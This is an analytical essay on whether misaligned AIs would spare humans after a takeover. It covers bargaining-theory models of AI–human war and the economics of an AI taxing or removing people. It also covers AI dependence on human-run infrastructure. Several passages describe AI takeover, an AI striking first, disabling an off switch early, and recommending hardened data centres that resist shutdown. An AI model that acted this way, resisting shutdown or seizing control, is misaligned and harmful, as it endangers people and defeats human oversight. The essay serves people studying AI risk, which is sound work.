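Christiano assumes that sparing people would require little sacrifice from the AI when it makes the decision. The Redwood notes describe several cases in which it would require more. An impatient AI, for example, might value everything 1% less for each month it had to wait. If sparing people delayed it by a month, it would lose 1% of that value, which is ten million times a billionth. Such an AI would spare people only if it cared about them a good deal.

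Competition between AIs could also make sparing humans a bigger sacrifice. The AIs as a group would lose almost nothing from a few days' delay, but an AI that fell a few days behind in a war could lose most of its share to the others. Christiano thinks this is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. An AI could also care slightly about humans but never act on it. People and organisations are very bad at carrying out their smallest priorities, even those that take little effort, although the Redwood notes suggest that AIs running a huge industrial expansion might be better at it.

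After allowing for these problems, the notes estimate that if misaligned AIs have taken over, industrial expansion has about a 25% chance of killing a large fraction of people and a 15% chance of causing extinction. Including deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that actively want to harm people raises the chance of extinction to about 25%. The author calls these "pretty low-effort notes", and every number in them is a guess. The breakdown is more useful than the totals because it shows which guess a reader would have to change to reach a different answer.

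Soares doubts that an AI's slight concern for people would protect them, even if acting on it took few resources. In his reply to Christiano, he wrote that an AI might well care a little about something resembling humans. But people who want to preserve nature might still change it deeply, for example to stop wild animals from suffering. An AI that was fond of people might similarly replace them with a version it preferred, which Soares counts as killing them.

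He and Yudkowsky go further on their book's website, in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* They imagine an AI that devotes a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish without safeguards, and the first person to wish for humanity's destruction would get it. It might hold people forever to the values of the 2020s. If it counted all animals as people, it might build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals on Earth. They use these examples to show that only a few of the many ways to care slightly about people would lead to lives people would want, not to predict what an AI would do.

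The examples make a good case that slight concern would not lead to a good future. They make a weaker case that humans would go extinct, because in most of them people, or digital copies of people, go on living. One commenter on Soares's essay suggested that an AI trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of beings that already exist, a kind of concern that would be harder to satisfy with a replacement. The AI wouldn't need to like humans, and it wouldn't create any if there were none, but it would leave the existing ones alone. No one knows whether training would produce this attitude, or whether it would last as the AI changed itself.

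### Trade between unequal partners

People might also survive by being useful. At present AI depends on human labour. The harder case is an AI that can do every job better than people can, and even then the economic theory of *comparative advantage* shows that both sides can gain from trade. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* illustrates this with two products:

| | Energy to make a hamburger | Energy to make a cat video |
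|---|---|---|
| Human | 10,000 joules | 10,000 joules |
| AI | 5 joules | 20 joules |

The AI is 2,000 times as efficient as the human at making hamburgers, but only 500 times as efficient at making videos. Suppose the human makes one video and swaps it for two of the AI's hamburgers. The human spends 10,000 joules making the video instead of 20,000 making two hamburgers. The AI spends 10 joules making the hamburgers instead of 20 making a video. Both are better off, even though the AI is more efficient at both tasks.

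This result is correct, but the example leaves out the energy needed to keep the human alive. A human body uses about 100 watts, or 8.6 million joules a day. If all of that energy went into making videos, the human would produce 864, while the AI could produce 432,000. When energy is scarce, the AI would therefore get 500 times as many videos by taking the human's food as by leaving the human to work. Yudkowsky similarly argues that nothing in the theory implies people could use the sunlight that reaches Earth to produce more of what a superintelligence wants than the superintelligence could.

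In a market, this problem would mean wages too low to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI* argues that comparative advantage ensures people have something useful to do, but that they would need other ways to make sure they can eat. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* expects AI to make human judgement more valuable in many jobs, but also accepts that the theory doesn't determine how the two sides divide the gains.

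The theory also assumes that both traders exist. It compares trading with a partner to leaving that partner alone, but an AI might have other options. Soares expects an AI to take people apart once it can turn their atoms into a better trading partner. It might also take what it wants without trading. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that nobody has to pay for goods they can seize or for work they can force others to do. Yudkowsky's example is the European conquest of the Americas, where the colonists could often profit more from the land than from trading with the people who lived on it. Force is less profitable when the victims can resist, and formal models of conflict, taxation and trade address this.

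### Horses, cows and ants

Horses show what can happen to workers who cost more to keep than they can earn. The United States had roughly 26 million horses and mules at their peak around 1915, but only about 3 million by 1960, after cars, lorries and tractors had taken over their work. Horses could still pull carts, and in theory they still had a comparative advantage in something, but their work was rarely worth the cost of feed and stabling. Owners bred fewer foals and sold many animals for slaughter.

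Horse numbers have since recovered to around seven million, mostly because people enjoy riding and keeping them. Soares takes this as support for his view, because the remaining horses depend on human affection, and he thinks people don't yet know how to make an AI feel anything similar. The recovery also supports Christiano's view, since some people's mild fondness for horses was enough to keep millions of large, expensive animals alive.

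*What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok, 2025) responds to the objection that AI could displace human workers as tractors displaced horses. The essay it defends, *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, argues that people and AIs can specialise and trade because people are far from perfect substitutes for AIs. It also predicts that people will own the AIs and spend the profits on things other people make. Horses had no such advantage, because they never owned the tractors. AI might also make food so cheap that even a very low wage would cover it, whereas tractors did less to lower the cost of keeping a horse.

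These are good reasons to doubt that ordinary economic competition would starve people. They would be much weaker after a takeover, when the AI would control the property and could decide whether anyone grew food for people.

Cows have done better than horses because people still want what they produce. Soares argues that one big reason people haven't replaced cows is that nobody can yet rearrange the matter in a cow into something more useful, and that cow numbers might collapse once companies can grow meat without them. Usefulness has also protected cows only in a limited way, since it has kept the species numerous without giving individual cows long lives or any freedom.

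People who doubt that an AI would trade with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. Grace examined this comparison in *We don't trade with ants* (2023), which partly prompted Soares to write his essay. She argues that ants could do many useful jobs, such as cleaning inside pipes, mending cracks in awkward places and keeping other insects off crops. People could not get most of these services by force. People don't trade with ants because they can't talk to them to explain a job or agree on terms, but an AI could easily talk to people.

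Grace's argument shows that being far more powerful than someone doesn't make trading with them pointless. But it works for ants partly because nobody can build a cheap machine that does what an ant does. If people could, they would have little reason to hire ants, even if the ants could talk. A superintelligence might be able to build a replacement for any human worker, so the argument applies best to the period before it can. The argument would also apply later if people could offer something a machine couldn't, such as information about themselves.

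Ants have survived without trading with people, because people have no use for most of the places where ants live and killing them all would take a lot of work. Builders who need a piece of ground do not check it for nests. An AI that needed only a little of the Earth might likewise leave most people alone, but one that wanted the whole surface would not.

### A population kept in reserve

An AI with no everyday use for people might still keep some as a backup. If a disaster disabled its machines, humans could repair or restart them. Living things also fail in different ways from computers, so a fault that stopped every machine might leave people unharmed.

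Feeding such a reserve of ten thousand people would take only about a million watts, roughly the average output of one large wind turbine. Suppose there is one chance in a trillion that the AI's whole civilisation will fail in a way that only people could put right. The reserve is then worth a trillionth of everything the AI hopes to achieve, which is far more than the AI could achieve with the energy needed to feed it. But the reserve would be worth keeping only if there were less than one chance in a trillion that its people would cause a disaster, perhaps by building a rival AI.

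The AI would also compare people with other kinds of backup. Sealed machines of several different designs, stored far apart, might be more reliable and would not need food, schools or guards. Making people safe to keep could also make them less useful as a backup. The AI would want them obedient and content, but after generations of living that way they might have lost the independence and inventiveness that made them worth keeping.

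Other versions of the idea depend less on repairs. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (Van Belle, 2026) proposes an "insurance or uncertainty principle", under which a superintelligence might protect older species because they could have qualities it couldn't recreate, such as sensations that require a biological body. Van Belle rates his confidence in this principle as high, but says no empirical evidence supports any of the principles on his list. He is writing about AIs that are conscious and hold moral beliefs, so his argument doesn't carry over directly to an indifferent AI.

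*Epistle to the Successor*, an appeal to a future AI, relies on the AI's interest in keeping its options open. An AI that expects to learn far more might later discover a reason to want humans. Bringing them back could take more resources than preserving them, and resurrected people would be less inclined to trust the AI. This is a sensible argument against hastily destroying anything irreplaceable, but a weaker one for keeping living people, because stored DNA, records and brain scans might preserve most of the same options with less trouble.

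In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, on their website, Yudkowsky and Soares say they think an AI is very unlikely to value people as historical relics, and that it would be horrible for people if it did. Such an AI could keep people locked away and unchanged, as a collector can keep a relic.

A reserve would also save very few people. Ten thousand survivors might be enough to prevent extinction, so an AI that wanted only a backup would have no reason to spare the other 99.9999% of humanity.

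## Theory: when a stronger AI would fight, bargain or trade

An AI that could gain by attacking people might gain more by making a deal with them, because fighting destroys things both sides could use. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders ever fight when a settlement would spare both sides the damage. His answer is the usual starting point for the bargaining theory of war, which several researchers have since applied to AI.

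### Why some deal beats a war

Suppose people and a misaligned AI both want control of the world's resources, which are worth 1 in total. If they go to war, the AI has a 70% chance of winning, and the winner takes everything. Each side also loses 0.1 in damage and effort from the war.

- The AI can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from a war, so it prefers any deal that gives it more than 0.6.
- People can expect 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so they prefer any deal that gives the AI less than 0.8.

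Any share for the AI between 0.6 and 0.8 is therefore better for both sides than war. This range is 0.2 wide, which equals the two sides' combined losses from fighting. As long as fighting causes some loss, such a range exists, even if the two sides' goals are completely opposed.

The deal may still be very bad for people. An AI that was certain to win, and would lose only 0.001 of what was at stake by fighting, would insist on at least 0.999 of it. A thousandth of the Earth wouldn't feed eight billion people, although a thousandth of the Sun's output is far more energy than the Earth receives.

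In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) applies bargaining theory only to AIs with roughly human-level power. He points out that such models don't apply to people who step on anthills, because the stronger side loses less as the gap in power grows. The theory is therefore most informative about an AI that could still lose.

### An AI that is still growing

Suppose everyone expects the AI's chance of winning to rise from 70% to 95%. The AI would then expect 0.85 from a war. People would expect 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05, so they would do better to surrender and get nothing. The AI could therefore demand anything from 0.85 to the whole, leaving people at most 0.15. Fighting now is worth 0.2 to them, which is more than they could get by waiting.

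The AI could make up the difference by giving people more today. But if more than about 94% of everything at stake comes after the rise, people do better to fight now, even if the AI offers them all of today's resources. That threshold falls to 80% if they expect the AI to leave them nothing later. In a contest over the long-term future, nearly everything at stake comes after the rise.

Both sides would prefer a permanent agreement that gave people 0.3. But once the AI had grown, it would have the power and a motive to break the agreement, and people can see this in advance. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal that is good for both sides fails because one of them could later gain by breaking it.

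The AI can follow the same reasoning. It would prefer peace while it grows, but if it expects people to attack, waiting has an expected value of only 0.6. If striking first would raise its chance of winning to 80%, the expected value is 0.7. So it strikes, although it would have left people alone for the time being if it trusted them to do the same.

The advantage of striking first can rule out a deal even if neither side is growing stronger. Suppose whoever strikes first gains 15 percentage points. People can then expect 0.35 from striking first, so they would give the AI no more than 0.65. The AI can expect 0.75 from striking first, so no division satisfies both. With these costs, any first-strike advantage above 10 points rules out a deal.

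Goldstein gives examples of wars and attacks that states launched to stop a rival's growth. Some historians think Germany went to war in 1914 partly because it feared Russia's growing strength. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. Goldstein expects AI to grow faster than any country has, because more data and computing power reliably improve it, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI can help to improve AI. He reports a later argument by Fearon that rational parties can still reach bargains during a gradual shift in power. That would avoid a war, but people could still lose their position through a series of small concessions.

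Some concessions would shift the balance of power between humans and AIs. Goldstein's examples are an off switch and a right for AIs to improve themselves. An AI that accepted an off switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, and people who allowed self-improvement would face a stronger opponent. He compares such concessions to the Golan Heights, high ground that would give whoever held it an advantage in the next war.

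It is less clear that people would notice the danger and act together. Companies make money from more capable AI, and an AI that could hide its growth would give them no reason to attack it. Governments may fear each other before they fear an AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory to countries racing to build a superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk that one will attack before another succeeds. Such a war could kill many people without any AI deciding to attack them.

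### Misjudged odds and unlimited war

Fearon's other main explanation for war is that the two sides disagree about who would win. If the AI puts its chance of winning at 80% and people put it at 50%, the AI demands at least 0.7 of what is in dispute and people offer at most 0.6. In general, no deal is possible if the gap between the two estimates is larger than the two sides' combined losses from fighting.

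Goldstein thinks such gaps are especially likely between people and AIs. Test scores don't translate into a chance of winning a war, and nobody has fought a war of this kind. Some weapons, such as germs, would probably be useless against machines. Many people may also refuse to believe that an AI could ever fight them, and so put their own chance of winning at 100%. A superintelligence might estimate the odds very accurately, but it would still have to convince people that it was right. It could prove its strength by revealing a flaw in the power grid, for example, but people would then fix the flaw.

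Goldstein's third cause concerns how far a war spreads. He gives each side a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one side limits the war, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Both sides do best when both show restraint, but with these numbers restraint is the better choice for a side only if it is more than 50% sure the other will show it too.

Human armies get some of that confidence from a shared understanding of borders and from each side's ability to attack the other's cities and civilians in return. AIs may have no comparable borders, cities or civilians, and their data centres may be inside human cities.

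Goldstein proposes remedies for all three causes:

- better measurement of what AIs can do, and AIs that reason more like people, so that both sides estimate the odds in the same way
- limits on how fast AI grows, and especially on AI that improves AI
- more similarities between the two sides, such as separate civilian and military AIs, physical bodies, or a territory for AIs, perhaps in Antarctica
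- a published price list, an idea he takes from the physicist Leo Szilard, that would match each human city with a computing cluster
- a role for AIs in democratic government, since democracies rarely fight each other

The limit on growth would have to be strict. In the worked example, people would have no reason to strike over a rise from 70% to 90%, but only if the AI kept giving them as large a share as it could. The proposal for a territory seems riskier, because a country full of power stations and chip factories is the kind of concession that shifts power. Peace between democracies may also depend on voters who fear dying in a war, and AIs with backup copies might not share that fear.

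### Giving an AI something to lose

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start from a situation in which the law treats AIs as property. A company that owns a misaligned AI has every reason to switch it off or retrain it, and the police and courts would back the company. Salib, who is a law professor, and Goldstein count any such step as an attack on the AI, which makes attacks by humans an ordinary part of running a software business. They give each combination of choices a value:

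| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The AI and people each do better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down.

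A right not to be deleted might prevent conflict, but only with certain payoffs. Salib and Goldstein imagine that people who can no longer delete an AI make it work for them instead, which gives the AI 1,500 and people 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to fighting, and people prefer using its labour to leaving it alone. This fails if a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000. The AI still needs more than 1,000 to obey, and people still need more than 3,000 to prefer the arrangement, so together they need more than 4,000 but have only 3,999 to share. The AI also has reason to doubt that people would respect a right that costs them money.

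Their preferred remedy is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. A contract never to attack would be worthless, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts could enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI provides a vaccine in return for computing time. The two sides could then keep making such bargains. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 exchanges each will have earned more than the 5,000 it could get from a surprise attack. The AI would also have property that a court could take away, so the threat of punishment would begin to deter it.

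Salib and Goldstein don't account for the two sides valuing later gains less. They say that doing so would generally just mean more exchanges are needed for trade to beat attacking, but if the AI is too impatient, no number of exchanges is enough. Each exchange must keep more than 99.94% of the weight of the one before, or the total gains from trade never reach the required 5,000. This is easy to satisfy if the two sides trade every day, since an AI could then discount the future by nearly 20% a year. If they trade once a year, even a 0.06% annual chance that trade will end is enough to make attacking better.

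The remedy also leaves mutual attack possible, because a side that expects an attack still does better to attack. Contracts lower the amount of trust that peace requires. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, each must be more than 50% sure that the other will keep the peace. If it is worth 20,000, a little over 6% is enough. Salib and Goldstein argue that law could help by giving both sides a shared expectation to settle on.

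They cite evidence that trade is associated with peace among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the general idea, but the groups involved had broadly similar abilities, and neither was about to stop needing the other.

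Salib and Goldstein say their remedy fails if human work becomes worthless to AIs, and they rely on comparative advantage to explain why it might keep some value. Comparative advantage protects people only if the AI is short of something people don't use. An AI short of computer chips could give people food and energy in return for looking after its machines, but an AI short of energy would rather keep the energy for itself.

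Peace in Salib and Goldstein's model depends on neither side knowing when the last exchange will be. If an AI knew when it would be able to power, repair and reproduce its hardware without human labour, it would have a reason to attack on that day, and people who knew the date would have a reason to attack earlier. They address part of this problem by denying AIs a right to improve or copy themselves or to keep their activities private. These limits would be hard to enforce on an AI that was already stronger than the courts.

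### A ruler who takes only part

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) asks what happens when no court can restrain the AI. The AI in his models gives no weight to human welfare and wants to make paperclips, for which it needs zinc that people own. Over four models, he removes human protections one after another.

**Sanctions.** In this case, an AI of moderate power can buy the zinc or steal it, and people can punish a theft. The AI buys the zinc if it expects punishment, and it should expect punishment only if people would be worse off tolerating the theft than punishing it.

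**Exit to a competing AI.** The AI is now too strong to punish, but equally strong AIs control other regions. If it steals everything, people move part of their production to a rival that takes less. To keep them, the AI might take only part of the zinc each year. Thompson calls this a "market for theft".

**The strong ruler.** In this case, people cannot leave. The AI can still gain by leaving them enough to keep them working, as a king can collect more over a long reign by taxing farmers than by seizing their seed corn. Suppose the AI could steal 100 units of zinc this year but would get only 10 in each later year, because people would stop producing a surplus. If it taxed them instead, it would get 40 every year. Taxing is better if the AI values next year's zinc at least two-thirds as much as this year's. Thompson expects an AI with no natural lifespan to be at least that patient.

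An AI with only one chance to steal from people has no reason to protect their future production. But people who know this can make just enough for themselves, which leaves nothing worth stealing. If the AI wants more, it has to trade on credit, paying people before they produce the goods. Suppose the AI values the zinc at 50 and getting what it needs elsewhere at 40. It will pay in advance if it discounts the goods by no more than 20% for the wait. Otherwise it ignores people, and they stay poor. Thompson adapts this from research on how producers in precolonial west central Africa dealt with bandits.

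Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three things at once: people can't punish the AI, they can't escape to another one, and the AI cares mostly about the short term. An AI capable of a takeover meets the first condition almost by definition. It meets the second if it has no equals, if the AIs cooperate with each other, or if people can't move. Even with several AIs, leaving may be difficult, because people can't take farmland or mines with them. Workers who left would also strengthen a rival, so an AI preparing for war might stop them.

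His case for optimism therefore rests mostly on the AI's patience, which protects people only if the AI gets more zinc by taxing them than by replacing them. Suppose the AI clears people off the land and its own machines then produce 60 units a year there. It gets 100 in the first year and 60 each year after, compared with 40 a year from taxes. Removing people is better for the AI at any level of patience, and the more it cares about the future, the more it gains by removing them. Thompson's condition that the AI be short-sighted no longer applies once machines can use the land better than people can. His models exclude this case by assuming that stealing everything always reduces what the AI gets later, an assumption he defends with comparative advantage.

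In his conclusion, he briefly argues that a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to steal, and that people might be able to pay it to stop if its industry harmed them. But it could still want people's land and energy, and it is hard to see what they could offer an AI that needs nothing from them.

A patient AI might also have to act as if it were impatient. If it thinks there is a 40% chance that its makers or a rival will replace it within a year, next year's zinc is worth only 60% as much to it as this year's, below the two-thirds needed for taxing to be the better policy. Developers replace their models often, so an AI that is only just strong enough to rebel could easily be in this position. Some researchers have proposed training AIs to care only about the short term, to make them less likely to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns, for a related reason, that this could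 backfire.

Even in the good outcomes of Thompson's models, people may not be free. An AI that taxes people who can't resist it has taken over, and Thompson accepts that the same logic applies to slavery, in which a patient AI would provide food and healthcare to keep its workers productive. The models give reasons to expect people to survive while their labour is valuable, but much weaker reasons to expect them to stay in control.

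### When AIs fight each other

People could also die in a war between AIs that had no conflict with humans. Christiano thought competition among AIs was the danger most likely to kill humanity after a takeover.

Bargaining theory applies to AIs too, and gives some grounds for hope. *Freeing Thucydides*, an essay about deals that AI systems might make on behalf of countries, argues that even agents with incompatible goals would rather hold a lottery, with odds weighted to suit both sides, than suffer the damage of a fight, unless they want each other to lose for its own sake. AIs might also be able to inspect each other's code, or jointly build a machine to enforce their agreement, which would solve commitment problems that human governments can't.

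But they would have to reach that agreement in time. If two AIs each doubled their industry every few months, the weaker could overtake the stronger within weeks, and each would have the same reason to strike early that people had in the example above. A deal would be hardest to make just after a takeover, when growth was fastest and nobody had yet built a way to enforce it.

Indifferent AIs would also leave human deaths out of their calculations. Suppose two equally strong AIs would each lose a tenth of what they value in a war. Each would give up that much to avoid fighting, whether the war would kill nobody or everyone on Earth. If they fight, neither has a reason to choose weapons that spare people. If they make peace, they can divide the planet between themselves without leaving any of it to humans.

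Competition among AIs can therefore both help and harm people. In Thompson's model, people are better off with several AIs than with one because they can move away from the greediest. But several AIs can also go to war with each other, and fear of war would make each of them less patient. People would gain most if the rival AIs were secure enough not to fight and still wanted human workers.

### Threats that deter and threats that provoke

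People's ability to harm an AI can deter it from attacking or give it a reason to attack. Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether people could still use that ability after the AI attacked. The figures below again assume that the AI has a 70% chance of winning a war.

| Situation | Least the AI would accept | Most people would give it |
|---|---|---|
| A war costs each side 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
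| People can retaliate, so a war costs the AI 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Whoever strikes first gains 15 points | 0.75 | 0.65 |

People's ability to retaliate makes more deals possible and lets them hope for better ones. It can protect them even from an AI that is certain to win. If such an AI expected to lose a fifth of what it wanted by fighting, it would do better to leave people any share up to a fifth than to fight.

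Unlike retaliation, an off switch is useless once the AI has disabled it, though it may be decisive if people use it first. An indifferent AI therefore gains a great deal by acting early. The ability to build a rival AI is similar, because the AI can remove it by killing people. Work that the AI still needs is more like retaliation, because an AI that killed the people running its power stations would lose their work even if nobody fought back.

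Salib and Goldstein mention an artificial version of this in a footnote. People could build a "dead hand" that would automatically destroy resources the AI wanted if it took over. The name comes from a Soviet system for launching nuclear missiles if the country's leaders were dead. A dead hand would be useless for a first strike, so it wouldn't give the AI a reason to hurry. But it would work only if the AI knew about it, believed the threat and couldn't secretly disable it. A superintelligence might well be able to disable it, and a false alarm could destroy resources that people need as much as the AI does.

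## Case evidence: what humans could damage and what AI still needs from them

People can deter or provoke an AI only if they can do it real damage. The worked examples above used made-up probabilities that they can, and the true probabilities cannot be worked out from records of past damage. But wars, accidents and ordinary breakdowns have shown which parts of an AI's equipment are easy to destroy, how long repairs take, and who does them.

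### The equipment behind an AI

A trained AI model is a file of numbers. A model with two trillion numbers, stored at two bytes each, takes up four terabytes and fits on one large hard drive, so people would struggle to destroy every copy of an AI that had spread. But a stored copy does nothing until it is run, and to plan, invent and direct machines on a large scale, the AI needs a great many specialised chips, which depend on a long chain of other equipment.

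One company, TSMC, makes most of the world's most advanced chips, mainly in Taiwan. It uses machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells. A new factory for such chips takes several years to build and equip. A one-gigawatt data centre uses about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces. Nearly all of that power turns to heat, so if the cooling stops, the chips have to shut down within minutes. Undersea cables carry almost all data between continents.

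Parts also break often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Software handled nearly all the interruptions by restarting the job, but technicians still have to replace parts that fail permanently.

Data centres are hard to hide and easy to attack. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) points out that their fences, guards and cameras keep out intruders but don't stop missiles. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes data centres as strategic assets and increasingly attractive targets for sabotage and war. It also reports that AI agents, which act without a human operator, now handle complex tasks in emergency response, transport, banking and healthcare. This gives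 an AI some protection, because people who attacked its data centres would cut off services they rely on.

### How long damage lasts

| Event | What stopped | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake, Taiwan, April 2024 | Many of TSMC's machines | Over 70% running within 10 hours |
| Fire at a Renesas chip factory, Japan, March 2021 | One important production line | About three months to full output |
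| Cooling failure at a data centre near Chicago, November 2025 | Trading on the CME futures exchange | About 10 hours |
| Blackout in Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | Power to almost the whole mainland | Nearly complete within a day |
| Volcanic eruption, Tonga, January 2022 | The country's only international cable | Five weeks |
| Drone strikes, Gulf states, March 2026 | Three Amazon data centres | Some sites still shut after six months |

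Recovery takes hours if equipment has only switched off, but months if it has to be rebuilt. The drone strikes come closest to what a threatened AI would have to worry about, because the damage was deliberate.

According to AP, Iranian drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, and another drone landed near one of its data centres in Bahrain. The strikes damaged buildings and disrupted power, and the water used to put out fires caused further damage. The disruption was local and customers could move their work elsewhere, whereas earlier software faults at the company had caused worldwide outages. Amazon groups its data centres into 39 regions, each with at least three separate zones. Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, told AP that losing a single data centre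 would hardly matter to Amazon, but losing several in one zone could leave too little capacity.

By September, facilities in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reported that Amazon had given no date for their recovery. The company then said it could not restart several of the sites, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). Some customers have permanently lost data, Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*.

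An AI spread over dozens of regions would have survived this attack much as Amazon did, but one that ran mainly in a single complex might not have. Iran hit ordinary cloud facilities. AI data centres tend to be far larger, which makes them easier targets, and far more expensive, at $50 billion or more per gigawatt, according to Hindustan Times. On that estimate, the five-gigawatt complex planned for Abu Dhabi would put at least $250 billion of equipment within range of the same drones. Officials there have talked of building underground.

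Ukraine's power grid has suffered much heavier damage. In the spring of 2024, Russian attacks knocked out about nine gigawatts of generating capacity, roughly half of the country's peak winter demand. The grid kept working, with long scheduled cuts, because neighbouring countries sent electricity and crews kept making repairs. An AI under attack would need similar crews, and at present they would have to be human.

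### States that might sabotage each other's AI

A state could also attack an AI because a rival country owns it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang consider what a state would do if a rival were close to building a superintelligence. The state would fear both that the rival would use the AI to dominate it and that the rival would lose control of the AI. They expect the state to sabotage the project rather than wait. If every major power knows this, each should hold back from racing to build a superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

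MAIM relies on attacking a rival's project before it succeeds, whereas the nuclear doctrine relies on retaliating after an attack. The attacks would start with covert interference and could escalate to open cyberattacks, then physical strikes, then wider hostilities. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want states to put data centres in remote areas, so that a strike would not kill civilians.

The most detailed objections concern whether sabotage would work. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, argues that sabotage would delay a project without stopping it. Developers can restore a corrupted training run from an earlier saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In exercises where people play the American and Chinese governments,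 the two sides commonly sabotage each other's AI projects, and both projects continue more slowly.

The delays could be short. If a country's computing capacity doubles every year, losing 11% of it sets the country back two months. Losing half sets it back a year, and losing 99% sets it back less than seven years. These figures assume that chip factories and power stations survive. An attacker who destroyed those as well could do much more lasting harm, which is one reason the MIRI essay favors states drawing their red lines around chip-making and large concentrations of chips.

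A state would also have to know when to attack. Hendrycks has suggested a red line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, a stage he expects to last for months. The MIRI essay replies that this stage could pass too quickly for anyone to react, or that developers could approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that chips and buildings are poor guides to progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that needed less computing power than its American competitors. A government that relied on counting chips might miss a breakthrough like this, or attack a large cloud-computing project that it mistook for a race to superintelligence.

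Other critics include Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and a group at the research organisation RAND that called the threats unilateral and coercive. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies to the RAND group that seeking total dominance is the real coercion, and that threatening to stop it is self-defence. That may be a fair reply about who the aggressor is, but hidden projects would still be just as hard to detect.

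The vulnerability may not last, either. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that better methods and hardware will eventually let developers do without huge data centres, and that AI-driven surveillance could make covert sabotage increasingly hard. States would then be left with threats of missile strikes, which could bring nuclear powers close to war.

These criticisms of deterrence between states are persuasive, and they also suggest that people would find it hard to stop a misaligned AI. Governments that can't tell how advanced a rival's AI is may also fail to notice that an AI has turned against them, especially if it hides this. If sabotage only slows a foreign project, it might only slow a misaligned AI too.

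Protecting AI from foreign attack could make this worse. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), by the RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller, recommends making the American AI industry more resilient, so that an attack on it would achieve less. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage. These are sensible ways to prevent a war between states. But a data centre built to survive enemy missiles is also harder for its own government to shut down by force, so a misaligned AI would have good reason to recommend building one.

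### What AI still needs people to do

Dependence on human labour is the main reason to doubt that an AI would want people dead. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, Noema, 2023) argues that AI doesn't compete with people for resources, because people supply them. It compares AI's need for people with people's need for the plants that make oxygen. A superintelligence would presumably understand this and try to preserve humanity. It could judge people superfluous only after many industries, and the supply chains that connect them, had been fully automated.

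Machines now do some of the work in every industry on that list, and all of it in none.

| Industry | What machines do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | Driverless trucks and trains carry ore at large mines in Western Australia | Repair the machines, and do most of the work at smaller mines |
| Shipping | Driverless vehicles and cranes move containers at some ports | Crew almost every cargo ship, with nearly two million seafarers |
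| Power | Software balances supply and demand, and solar farms need few staff on site | Build plants and lines, supply fuel, repair storm damage |
| Chip-making | Overhead carriers take silicon wafers from one machine to the next | Install, adjust and mend the machines (TSMC has over 80,000 employees) |
| Data centres | Software moves work away from broken servers | Construct the buildings, wire them and replace parts |
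| Internet cables | Underwater vehicles bury and inspect cable | Crew the repair ships and join broken ends |

Machines do best at repetitive tasks in controlled surroundings. Repairs are much harder to automate because each fault is a little different and may be in a place that is difficult to reach. The world had about 4.7 million industrial robots at the end of 2024, about one for every 770 workers, and most of these robots repeat a fixed set of movements. Companies have begun selling humanoid robots for more varied work, but so far in small numbers compared with the workforce they would have to replace.

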